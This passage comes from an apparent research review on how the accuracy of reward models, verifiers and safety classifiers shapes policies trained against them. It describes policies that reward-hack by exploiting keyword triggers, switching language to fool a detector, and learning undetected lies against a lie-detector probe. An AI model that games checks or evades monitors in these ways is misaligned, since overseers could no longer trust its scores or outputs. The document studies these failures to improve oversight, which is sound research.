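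*Calibration error*, a common measure, correlated only weakly with the policy's result, at 0.173 for best-of-n and 0.063 for PPO. It compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, so a model that is 80% sure should be right 80% of the time. A scoring model can be well calibrated overall and still make errors that a policy can exploit.

How well accuracy predicts the resulting policy also depends on the amount of optimisation. In a separate set of PPO runs, raising the KL penalty from 0 to 0.05, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point, increased the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.67. However, the most accurate reward model became less likely to give the best policy, with the average reciprocal rank falling from 0.52 to 0.40. Wen and colleagues explain that the penalty also limits how far a good reward model can improve its policy, so chance has more influence on the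 final ranking.

### A simple model of the loss

Why should a reward model's accuracy predict anything about the policy? Wen and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which a reply's score is its true quality plus random noise:

score = truth + noise

Suppose a reply's score is the sum of its true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for high scores then selects for both higher quality and positive noise, so the true quality of the selected replies rises by less than their scores do.

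Let d be the share of the apparent gain that is real. It depends on how widely the truth and the noise vary:

d = variance of truth / (variance of truth + variance of noise)

If the noise varies as much as the true value, d is 0.5, so a policy whose average score rises by 2 points has really improved by 1 point.

Wen and colleagues solved the relation between d and accuracy numerically, but it also has a closed form. Take two random replies. The difference between their true qualities and the difference between their scores are both normally distributed, and the correlation between these differences is √d. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. A standard result for normal variables gives the probability of that:

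accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

An accuracy of 75% therefore corresponds to d = 0.5. The model also predicts that the normalised drop ratio for best-of-n is √d for any n.

| Accuracy | Share of the apparent gain that is real (d) | Predicted NDR for best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.31 |
| 65% | 21% | 0.45 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.71 |
| 85% | 79% | 0.89 |
| 95% | 98% | 0.99 |

At the usual accuracies of 60–75%, then, between a tenth and a half of the improvement in score would be real. The model is still optimistic, because it predicts that selecting harder always improves the policy, though with diminishing returns. Among replies with a given score, the average true quality is d times that score (measuring both from their averages), so a higher score always means a better reply on average.

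Gao and colleagues found that a policy's true reward first rises and then falls under strong optimisation, and Wen and colleagues saw the same in some of their experiments. When the gold judge was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, true reward hardly fell as n increased. When the judge was trained with 15% of labels flipped, true reward fell noticeably for nearly all of the substitutes, including some about as accurate as substitutes in the first case.

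So the noise in real reward models cannot be both normally distributed and independent of the truth. Either some bad replies get high scores for a systematic reason, or the largest errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Neither problem affects accuracy much. Suppose 0.1% of replies are bad ones that a reward model scores above everything else. They appear in about 0.2% of random pairs, so they can lower its accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-1,280, the setting in this experiment, would still return one of them 72% of the time.

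### Can a less accurate reward model give a better policy?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that it can. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training language models with reward models.) They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They rewarded relevance, factuality and completeness in separate experiments.

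Chen and colleagues got reward models of different accuracy by stopping their training at different points. Accuracy here means the share of correct yes-or-no labels, so these reward models resemble safety classifiers more closely than most do. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. In all three tasks and for all three policy sizes, the best policy came from a reward model with what they call moderate accuracy. They show the peaks on surface plots but don't give the exact accuracies at which they occur.

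This result calls for caution, partly because the judges that scored the final policies were only 69.6% to 77.8% accurate, about the same as the best reward models used in training. Chen and colleagues also searched over many combinations of reward model and training length for the best policy. The search included many moderately accurate reward models but only one that was the most accurate, so the best policy would often come from a moderately accurate one by chance alone. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the most accurate reward model doesn't always produce the best policy than that moderate accuracy is a good target.

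Chen and colleagues think that highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting. They also noticed that the reward models behind the best policies gave more variable rewards for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. Later work treated this variability as central.

### Accurate but slow

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy poorly. This can happen because accuracy depends only on the order in which the model ranks replies, while policy-gradient training also depends on how far apart the replies' rewards are.

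Suppose a policy writes one of two replies to a prompt, each half of the time. One reward model gives the better reply 1 and the worse reply 0, while another gives them 0.51 and 0.50. Both rank the pair correctly, so both are 100% accurate, but the second pushes the policy toward the better reply only one-hundredth as strongly.

Multiplying the second model's rewards by 100 would fix this toy case, but it would not help a reward model that uses most of its range to separate replies the policy almost never writes. Razin and colleagues measure the separation that matters with *reward variance*, the variance of the reward over the policy's own replies to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference in reward between two such replies. Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy, so the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for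 another.

They prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient, which determines how training changes the policy, shrinks along with the variance. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, so a gradient that starts small stays small for a long time.

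A second theorem covers policies that can adjust the probability of each reply separately. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it quickly. The inaccurate one can rank all but one good reply wrongly and still train the policy quickly, because it gives that reply a much higher reward than the others.

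Best-of-n uses only the reward model's ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, however close together the rewards are. This is another reason accuracy might predict best-of-n results better than PPO results.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold judge. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of reply pairs, ranging from pairs that all came from the policy itself to pairs that all came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of replies by other models. They made a sixth by moving the gold judge's rewards closer together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale so that the variances could be compared.

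| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of training pairs from the policy | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% from the policy | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% from the policy | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% from the policy | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% from the policy | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Gold judge | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |
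| Gold judge, squeezed | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

Of the five trained reward models, the one most accurate on UltraFeedback was the least accurate on the policy's own replies. A developer choosing by ordinary held-out accuracy would have picked it. Razin and colleagues found that when a reward model was accurate on other models' replies but not on the policy's, it trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

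The squeezed gold judge improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than the gold judge itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's replies and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, and the negative correlations arise partly because Razin and colleagues built one of the models to be both accurate and slow.

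Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. Policies trained against more accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

For safety, low accuracy is more dangerous than low variance, even though both can produce equally disappointing policies on a fixed training budget. When low variance slows training, the policy keeps roughly the violation rate it started with, and the developer can see that its score has not improved. Low accuracy can lead to reward hacking, where the policy exploits the reward model's errors and the score does not reveal the failure.

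### Variance between equally good replies

Reward variance can also be high because a reward model scores equally good replies differently. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that these differences do harm, while differences between good and bad replies help. For example, a model asked to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019 could correctly name any of several singles and doubles champions. Skywork V1, a well-known reward model, scored the champions other than Simona Halep from −1.3 down to −19.3, and scored one of them below a player who had won nothing that year.

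Ordinary accuracy tests rarely show how a reward model scores equally good replies, because they use pairs in which one reply is supposed to be better. On a set of prompts with several correct answers, Skywork V1 scored a correct answer clearly above an incorrect one 99.2% of the time, but gave two equally good answers roughly equal scores only 42.4% of the time.

A policy can learn from these meaningless differences. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on a mixture in which 80% of the pairs rewarded following instructions correctly and 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly" over equally correct confident language. The policy first got better at following instructions, but with further training it hedged more and followed instructions less well. Grouping replies with similar rewards and giving each group a single reward reduced the problem. With four public reward models,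 this grouping significantly improved the trained policy in 10 of 24 comparisons and never made it significantly worse.

A pass-or-fail safety classifier is an extreme version of this grouping. Every output that passes gets the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor one style of safe reply over another, or a safe reply over a violation the classifier missed.

If a policy's outputs pass with probability p, the variance of a pass-or-fail reward is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 1. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) uses this variance to measure the learning signal in group-based methods such as GRPO, where the policy learns nothing from a group of outputs with identical rewards.

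In the running example, 88.7% of outputs pass classifier A before training and 98.7% pass afterwards. If every prompt had the same pass rate, the share of eight-output groups in which every output passes would rise from 38% to 90%. The classifier would have almost stopped influencing the policy, although 27 of every 1,000 outputs would still be violations it misses. A developer would therefore see the classifier's signal fade both when a policy has become safe and when it has learned to avoid detection.

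### Results with public reward models

Razin and colleagues also trained several language models with four publicly available reward models. No single reward model was best for every language model. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest reward variance, produced the largest gains in its own score for every policy. It was also the least accurate on RewardBench, and those gains did not lead to higher true reward.

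The following year, members of the same group ran a larger test in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026). They trained four language models against each of 13 public reward models, three times per combination, again with ArmoRM as the gold judge. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, even though they measured accuracy on the training prompts, which should have strengthened the correlation. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer public test set, was substantially less predictive. Low correlations like these have led some researchers to design benchmarks specifically to predict training results, as in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026).

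*R-Align* (2026) found something similar for generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Across three benchmarks, the correlation between the accuracy of their verdicts and the performance of the trained policies ranged from 0.22 to 0.38.

These correlations are lower than the 0.75 that Wen and colleagues found partly because the reward models were so similar in accuracy. The 13 reward models in the study by Shang and colleagues were all between 77.8% and 86.4% accurate on the training prompts. On one of the *R-Align* benchmarks, the range was only 73% to 76%. Other differences between reward models easily outweigh such small differences in accuracy. The low correlations don't mean that a 60% accurate reward model is as good as a 90% accurate one. But developers usually choose between reward models that are all fairly accurate, and accuracy offers little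 guidance in that choice.

The training method also affects which differences between reward models matter. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared three reward models that did about equally well with best-of-n. Under PPO, two of them soon led to reward hacking, and the policy's true score fell. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, used one recipe with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The policy trained with the smallest raised its reward largely by writing longer replies, while the largest kept reply length much more stable and gave the best results on a chat benchmark. The report concludes that vulnerability to reward hacking is decisive in how well a reward model works.

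One reward model in the experiment by Shang and colleagues, internlm2-1.8b-reward, shows how much can depend on the policy:

| Policy | Change in true reward with internlm2 | Range for the other 12 reward models |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | +0.28 | +0.21 to +0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.22 | +0.24 to +0.37 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.97 | +2.01 to +2.26 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −1.95 | +0.35 to +0.46 |

One reward model, with an accuracy of 82.8%, was used to train four policies. Of the 13 reward models, it gave the best result for OLMo-2-1B, but it made Llama-3.2-1B much worse. A GPT-4 model preferred the trained Llama policy's replies to the untrained version's only 0.9% of the time. Seven of the other reward models were less accurate, but none of them made any of the four policies worse.

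## Does the number of errors matter more than their kind?

The same reward model can improve one policy and ruin another, so the number of errors it makes can't fully explain the result. To separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their kind, researchers need to control both. This is easiest with automatic checkers, which mark a language model's answers to maths or coding problems as right or wrong. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model being trained is the policy, and it earns 1 for each answer the checker accepts and 0 for each it rejects. Experimenters can start with a perfect checker and add errors in whatever number and kind they choose. Here, a miss is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a false alarm is a right answer that it rejects.

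Applying these results to safety classifiers is an inference. In these experiments, most of the policy's answers are wrong at the start, whereas safety violations are usually rare. Right answers can also be hard to find, but a policy can nearly always produce a safe output by refusing. Finally, the answer checker supplies the whole reward, while a safety classifier's reward usually competes with one for helpfulness or speed.

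### Random errors weaken the signal

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and not on anything else about the answer. Call the miss rate m and the false-alarm rate f. A right answer then earns the reward with probability 1 − f and a wrong one with probability m. The difference is

J = (1 − f) − m = 1 − m − f

Methods such as GRPO subtract the group's average reward, so the policy learns only from differences in reward between answers. With a perfect checker, the average difference between right and wrong answers is 1. Random errors multiply this difference by Youden's index, J. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the speed of learning but not its direction.

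Unlike accuracy, J does not depend on how common violations are. Classifier A in the running example has a J of 0.93. A classifier that passes everything is 90% accurate on the same outputs, but its J is 0. On the trained policy's outputs, A's accuracy was still 96.3%, while its J had fallen to 0.09.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J implies for a whole training run. If p is the share of wrong answers to a problem, their simplest model gives

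dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero, the policy drifts without improving, and below zero, wrong answers take over. As long as J is positive, noise affects how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps.

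That prediction assumes no KL penalty. With one, the policy settles where the reward balances the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If J is lower, the policy gives more wrong answers at that point, and more training does not make up for the noise.

A positive J is also not enough to deter violations when the reward combines a safety classifier's penalty with a task score. Suppose each flagged output loses λ points. If errors are random, a violation loses on average only λJ points more than a safe output, so violations still increase total reward whenever they add more than λJ points to the task score. With λ = 10, the effective penalty is 9.3 points when J is 0.93 and 0.9 points when J is 0.09.

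### Testing J on code generation

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped the verdicts of the unit tests at chosen rates, used no KL penalty and ran each setting five times. The starting policy solved 12.8% of the validation problems. That figure and the error rates together determine how accurate each checker would be on the starting policy's answers:

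| J | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Checker's accuracy at the start | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 81% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 91% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 39% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 41% | 0.16% |

The policies' results follow the order of their checkers' J, not their accuracy. The 91% accurate checker trained a worse policy than the 81% accurate one. A checker with 39% accuracy improved the policy slightly, while one with 41% accuracy destroyed it.

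The experiment confirms the change of direction at J = 0, but training stopped after two passes through the problems, too early to show whether the noisy runs would eventually have reached 20.8%.

J also does not explain why the two checkers at 0.3 gave different results. Rad and colleagues connect the gap to their formula for late training, but that formula predicts faster progress when there are no false alarms, which would favour the run that scored 14.6%. The σ in the equation is a more plausible explanation. The checker with false alarms rejects most right answers and every wrong one, so almost all rewards are 0, σ is small and each rare reward has a large effect. At the starting success rate, J/σ is about 1.6 for this checker and 0.7 for the one with misses. But the equation assumes very large groups. In groups of eight answers, as Rad and colleagues used, the advantage shrinks from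 about 2.3-fold to 1.25-fold.

### How much noise can a policy tolerate?

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the larger Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems with PPO. For 40% of the questions, they reversed every reward, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. Averaged over questions, J was 0.2. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard test, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were reversed. When they reversed the rewards for half of the questions, J was 0 and the policy failed to learn, as the theory predicts.

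Other models tolerate fewer errors. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when rewards were reversed on only 30% of questions, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning. They think Qwen could already reason before this training, which mainly brought the ability out.

In one experiment, researchers rewarded Qwen for phrases such as "First I need to" without checking its answers. Its score peaked at 70.21%, then declined as its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before giving an answer. Since a policy can reach 70% with no answer checking, reaching 72% with a noisy checker is weak evidence that the checker was good enough.

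Qwen may also have seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that contaminated training data makes results of this kind unreliable. Gupta and Joshi cite its finding that a maths version of Qwen2.5 could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) concludes that tolerance to noise depends on the fit between model and task, and that contamination alone does not explain it. On either account, J leaves out something important about the policy because it describes only the checker.

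It also matters whether the noise affects single answers or whole groups of answers to the same question. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding study in which flipping 10% of single verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2. Lv and colleagues, however, expected flips of single answers to do little harm.

Studies of learned judges, whose errors were not injected, don't show a common accuracy threshold either. On open-ended questions, Lv and colleagues found that a policy trained with an 85%-accurate reward model was only slightly better than one trained with a 75%-accurate model, with a net win rate of 4%. A policy trained with a 65%-accurate model did much worse. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training against judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse, while training against judges with at least 92%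 accuracy improved it. The studies used different tasks and accuracy tests, so an accuracy that is adequate in one setting can be harmful in another.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A policy can't learn anything from random errors, because no change in its answers makes a miss more likely. A *systematic* error depends on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word, and a policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature. A systematic miss is an exploitable error if the policy can trigger it often enough to be rewarded for it.

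Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They gave each otherwise perfect checker a single flaw and trained two models with them for 500 steps. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the test problems and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%.

| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
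| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did limited damage even at a rate of 50%. Random misses hurt Qwen slightly more than random false alarms did, as in the experiment by Rad and colleagues, but random false alarms hurt OLMo more. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites a third experiment, on school-level maths problems, in which random false alarms also did more damage. So there is no general rule about which kind of random error is worse.

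Systematic misses can have very different effects, as the two keywords show. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" started its answers with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. Once nearly every answer contained the word and so earned the reward, there was little signal for further improvement, and the policy's score levelled off. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling a Python program, followed by an invented output. It could not run the program, so that output was usually wrong. Training reinforced this habit until the policy had almost stopped solving the problems.

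The initial number of errors did not predict whether a policy would improve or collapse. Egashira and colleagues found that a policy can collapse even when the checker's initial miss rate is very low, which puts J close to 1. Another checker rejected every answer written in English, so its false-alarm rate began near 100% and J was close to 0. Both policies, Qwen and OLMo, still learned to get around it and improved. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify them.

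Removing some of a checker's errors can even make the trained policies worse. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted nearly right answers and halved the range it accepted, so that it passed only answers slightly too high, or only answers slightly too low. The new checker made strictly fewer errors, but the policies trained against it were worse, especially OLMo. A likely reason is that errors on both sides leave the right answer in the middle of the rewarded range, while errors on one side pull the policy away from it.

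### Which triggers do the damage?

Egashira and colleagues measured a trigger's *conditional advantage* to predict its effect. They scored the starting model's answers with a perfect checker and calculated how many standard deviations each score was above or below the average for its question. The conditional advantage is the average of these values over the answers that contain the trigger. It is positive if those answers are right more often than others and negative if they are wrong more often.

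They then trained OLMo against 51 different three-word triggers, one per run. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common trigger with a negative advantage, "reason step by", led to collapse, and the policy repeated the prompt over and over instead of answering. When a trigger with a similar negative advantage was rare, the policy learned to answer correctly before it learned to exploit the trigger, and the trigger's use declined. Triggers with a positive advantage spread whether they were common or rare, because the policy learned them along with correct answers, and the score then levelled off.

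Gupta and Joshi summarise this by saying that the damage follows the trigger's conditional advantage multiplied by its starting frequency. This product is a useful rule of thumb but not a formula, because it is only about twice as large for "reason step by" as for "let me verify", yet one run ended at 2% and the other at 89%. The effect looks more like a threshold, and the sign of the advantage determines whether the policy collapses or merely stops improving.

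How reliably the trigger works matters too. When "python" earned the reward only half the time, the policy never learned to exploit it and did almost as well as with a perfect checker. At 80%, Qwen's score began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps. One explanation is that once the policy can solve more than half of the problems honestly, doing so earns more reward than a trigger that works half the time. The other flaws also did less harm when they were less reliable.

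The same flaw can be harmless to a different policy. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. It never wrote the word during training, so it was never rewarded for it, and it learned normally.

By analogy, the most worrying features for a safety classifier are those that make it pass an output, that the policy already produces fairly often, and that tend to accompany violations. If a classifier passes anything framed as fiction, and the policy's fictional replies contain more harmful detail than its other replies, the flaw resembles the "python" case. If the classifier instead passes anything with a polite opening, and polite replies are usually safe, the flaw resembles the "Certainly" case. The classifier then stops influencing the policy but does not push it toward harm, though a separate reward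 for helpfulness still could.

### How missed errors spread

Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory of exploitable errors the field's largest gap. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, supply part of one. They assume a fixed checker with no false alarms and a policy that follows the exact gradient of its reward. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They prove that q grows exactly when

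(s_missed − s_right) · (s_right − s_rejected) + q · ‖s_missed − s_right‖² > 0

Each s is the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make one group of answers (missed wrong answers, right answers or rejected answers) more likely. The first term is positive when a change that favours right answers over rejected ones also favours missed answers over right ones. The second term is never negative and increases with q.

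While misses are rare, q is close to zero and the first term determines whether they spread. They do so only if learning the task also makes them more likely. Once misses are common, the second term can sustain their growth, because the policy learns from the examples it produces. An error's early frequency therefore matters, as in the trigger experiments, though the condition for growth can change as the parameters change.

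Moya and colleagues also show that a developer cannot detect the problem from the training record, even if it includes every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient. Training never uses the true correctness of accepted answers, so the record looks the same whether all of those answers are right or many are wrong. To calculate a safety classifier's miss rate or its J, a developer therefore needs a trusted check of some of the outputs the classifier passed.

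A few trusted checks can also help during training. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten fixed most of the damage from "Certainly" and from accepting nearly right answers, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step. In most cases the policies kept using the trigger but combined it with right answers, so the flawed checker's miss rate still rose to 100% while the policies' true scores improved.

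### Flaws that nobody injected

Keyword triggers are artificial, and natural flaws range from nearly harmless to disastrous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines Python unit tests that accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these leaks inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on held-out problems, and that the amount of wrong code the tests accepted did not grow over 800 training steps.

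Language-model judges have failed much more severely. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that learned to answer with the words "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs because the judge tended to approve them. With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

The difference is probably how widely a single trick works. A wrong program that passes one problem's tests will usually fail another's, so the policy would have to find a new flaw for every problem, whereas a phrase that raises a judge's score can work on every prompt. Safety classifiers for language models are closer to judges, since one learned model scores replies to every kind of request.

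### Error rates that move with the policy

A checker can become less reliable as the policy improves, even when there is no trick to exploit. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without seeing the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Since J is the rejection rate for wrong answers minus the false-alarm rate, the checker's J on Qwen3-32B's solutions could be no higher than 0.17.

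Weaker models often made obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models tended to make an early error and then reason consistently from it, which produced a convincing solution with the wrong answer. False alarms, by contrast, depended mainly on the difficulty of the problem. Judges often worked out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems that answer was more likely to be wrong.

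If safety classifiers behave the same way, testing one on violations written by a weak model would understate how many it misses from a stronger model. But Zhou and colleagues compared separate models, none of which had trained against the judge. Gupta and Joshi caution that nobody had directly measured during reinforcement learning how much tests on fixed outputs understate the exploitable misses.

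Several experiments come close to measuring how the miss rate of a naturally flawed checker changes during training. Egashira and colleagues tracked the miss rate on the policy's own answers throughout training. With the checker that accepted nearly right answers, it approached 100% by about step 50, but they had injected the flaw themselves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a weak judge graded medical answers against a checklist. Among the items the judge newly credited, the share that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training, while a strong judge showed no such trend. The weak judge's flaw was natural, but the figures are for the share of credits that were wrong, not the miss rate.

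*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, published in November 2026, a month after Gupta and Joshi's survey, responds to the finding that overall error rates do not predict the damage. It starts from an exact true reward and degrades the checker in meaningful ways instead of at random, to trace the damage to a particular property of the checker. Because the flaws are again deliberate, the paper does not show how an ordinary learned judge's miss rate changes as a single policy trains against the judge and grows stronger.

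## What happens when language models are trained against safety classifiers?

Most of the experiments on answer checkers used errors that researchers had added. Cundy and Gleave ran the closest equivalent with a real safety classifier, a lie detector whose miss rate they could adjust. With the same dataset and detector, they trained one policy that lied in 8% of its replies and another that lied in 93%.

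### A lie detector in the labelling process

The experiment assumes a developer with two kinds of rater. Expensive raters fact-check each reply and prefer the truth, while cheap raters don't check and prefer a pleasing lie. The developer can't afford to have expensive raters check every reply, so it trains a lie detector on a small set of their labels and then sends the expensive raters only the replies that the detector flags.

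Cundy and Gleave used language models to write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example contains background facts, a question about them, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. A reply counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it.

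The detector is a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, that takes as input the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It gives each reply a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a verdict. Moving the cut-off trades misses for false alarms. The accuracies below follow from the error rates, given that half of the replies are lies:

| False-alarm rate | Lies caught | Miss rate | Accuracy |
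|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 68% | 32% | 84% |
| 1% | about 91% | 9% | 95% |
| 25% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 87% |

As before, an undetected lie counts for 2 points, the truth for 1 and a caught lie for −1. The formula that gives an undetected lie a 73% chance of beating the truth gives a caught lie a 12% chance, although the paper states 5%. An expensive rater reviews every flagged reply and recognizes the true ones, so false alarms don't change the labels and only missed lies can mislead the policy.

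Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned Llama on the preferred replies, which gave them a mostly honest starting policy. They then trained it further with either direct preference optimisation (DPO) or GRPO. DPO makes the preferred reply in each fixed pair more likely relative to the rejected one, and the policy generates no replies during training. GRPO needs a reward model, so they trained one on the same labels and used it to score the policy's own replies in groups of eight.

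GPT-4o judged the finished policies on new prompts. Under GRPO, more than 85% of replies were deceptive once the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies. With detectors that caught over 90%, the policies were mostly honest. Under DPO, deception rose only gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Three single runs show the range:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught in the original data | Deceptive replies after training |
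|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Each figure in the last column comes from 100 prompts, so the gap between 8% and 15% could be due to chance. GPT-4o also disagreed with human labels 9% of the time. Neither problem could explain the gap between 8% and 93%.

### Why the policy flipped

A simple calculation shows that the detector's average miss rate can't account for the deceptive policies. Suppose a policy lies without regard to what the detector catches. If the detector catches a share t of these lies, a lie earns on average

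2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Telling the truth earns 1, so lying earns more only if t is below one-third. At t = 57% a lie would earn just 0.29, yet the policy trained with that detector lied almost all the time. Its lies must have escaped detection far more often than the lies in the original data did. Cundy and Gleave found that the trained policies' lies nearly always passed the detector used in their training. The detector's score on the original data did not measure how far a policy could exploit the detector's errors.

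The same calculation helps to explain why DPO led to less lying. With a detector that catches 82% of lies, the lie is labelled as the preferred reply in about 23% of pairs. The DPO policy lied in 15% of its replies, so it seems to have learned the general preference for truth but not which lies the detector would miss. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to the lack of exploration, since the policy never gets feedback on its own replies.

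Under GRPO, the reward model also has to learn which lies are rewarded, and a sensitive detector leaves it few examples to learn from. A more capable reward model needs fewer examples. One trained directly on the point values produced deceptive policies at catch rates up to about 75%, compared with about 60% for the standard reward model. The standard model's threshold is lower in this comparison than in the main results, so the exact figure is uncertain. A detector that is adequate for one training setup may therefore be inadequate for one that learns faster.

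Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend across policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Lies were easier to detect in larger models. The probability that the detector scored a random lie above a random truth rose from 98.1% for the smallest model to 99.5% for one with 70 billion parameters. But they expect larger models to learn from fewer examples too, so the two effects could cancel out.

### The KL penalty

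When the detector caught 68% of lies, the outcome depended on the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point. A weak penalty (β below 0.05) produced policies in which about 90% of replies were undetected lies, and the deception rate fell towards zero as β increased. When the detector caught 91% of lies, the penalty had much less effect, and no significant effect for DPO.

The penalty helps here because it keeps the policy close to its starting point, which is honest. If the starting policy were deceptive, the penalty would keep the trained policy close to that deceptive behavior. The penalty also limits what else the policy can learn from the reward. Cundy and Gleave doubt that strong penalties are practical for the largest models, since developers of reasoning models have been using increasingly weak ones.

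Held-out accuracy did predict the outcome of this experiment, in that catching more lies led to more honest policies. But the effect had a threshold, whose position depended on the algorithm, the reward model and the KL penalty. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% could greatly change a GRPO policy but would change a DPO policy only modestly.

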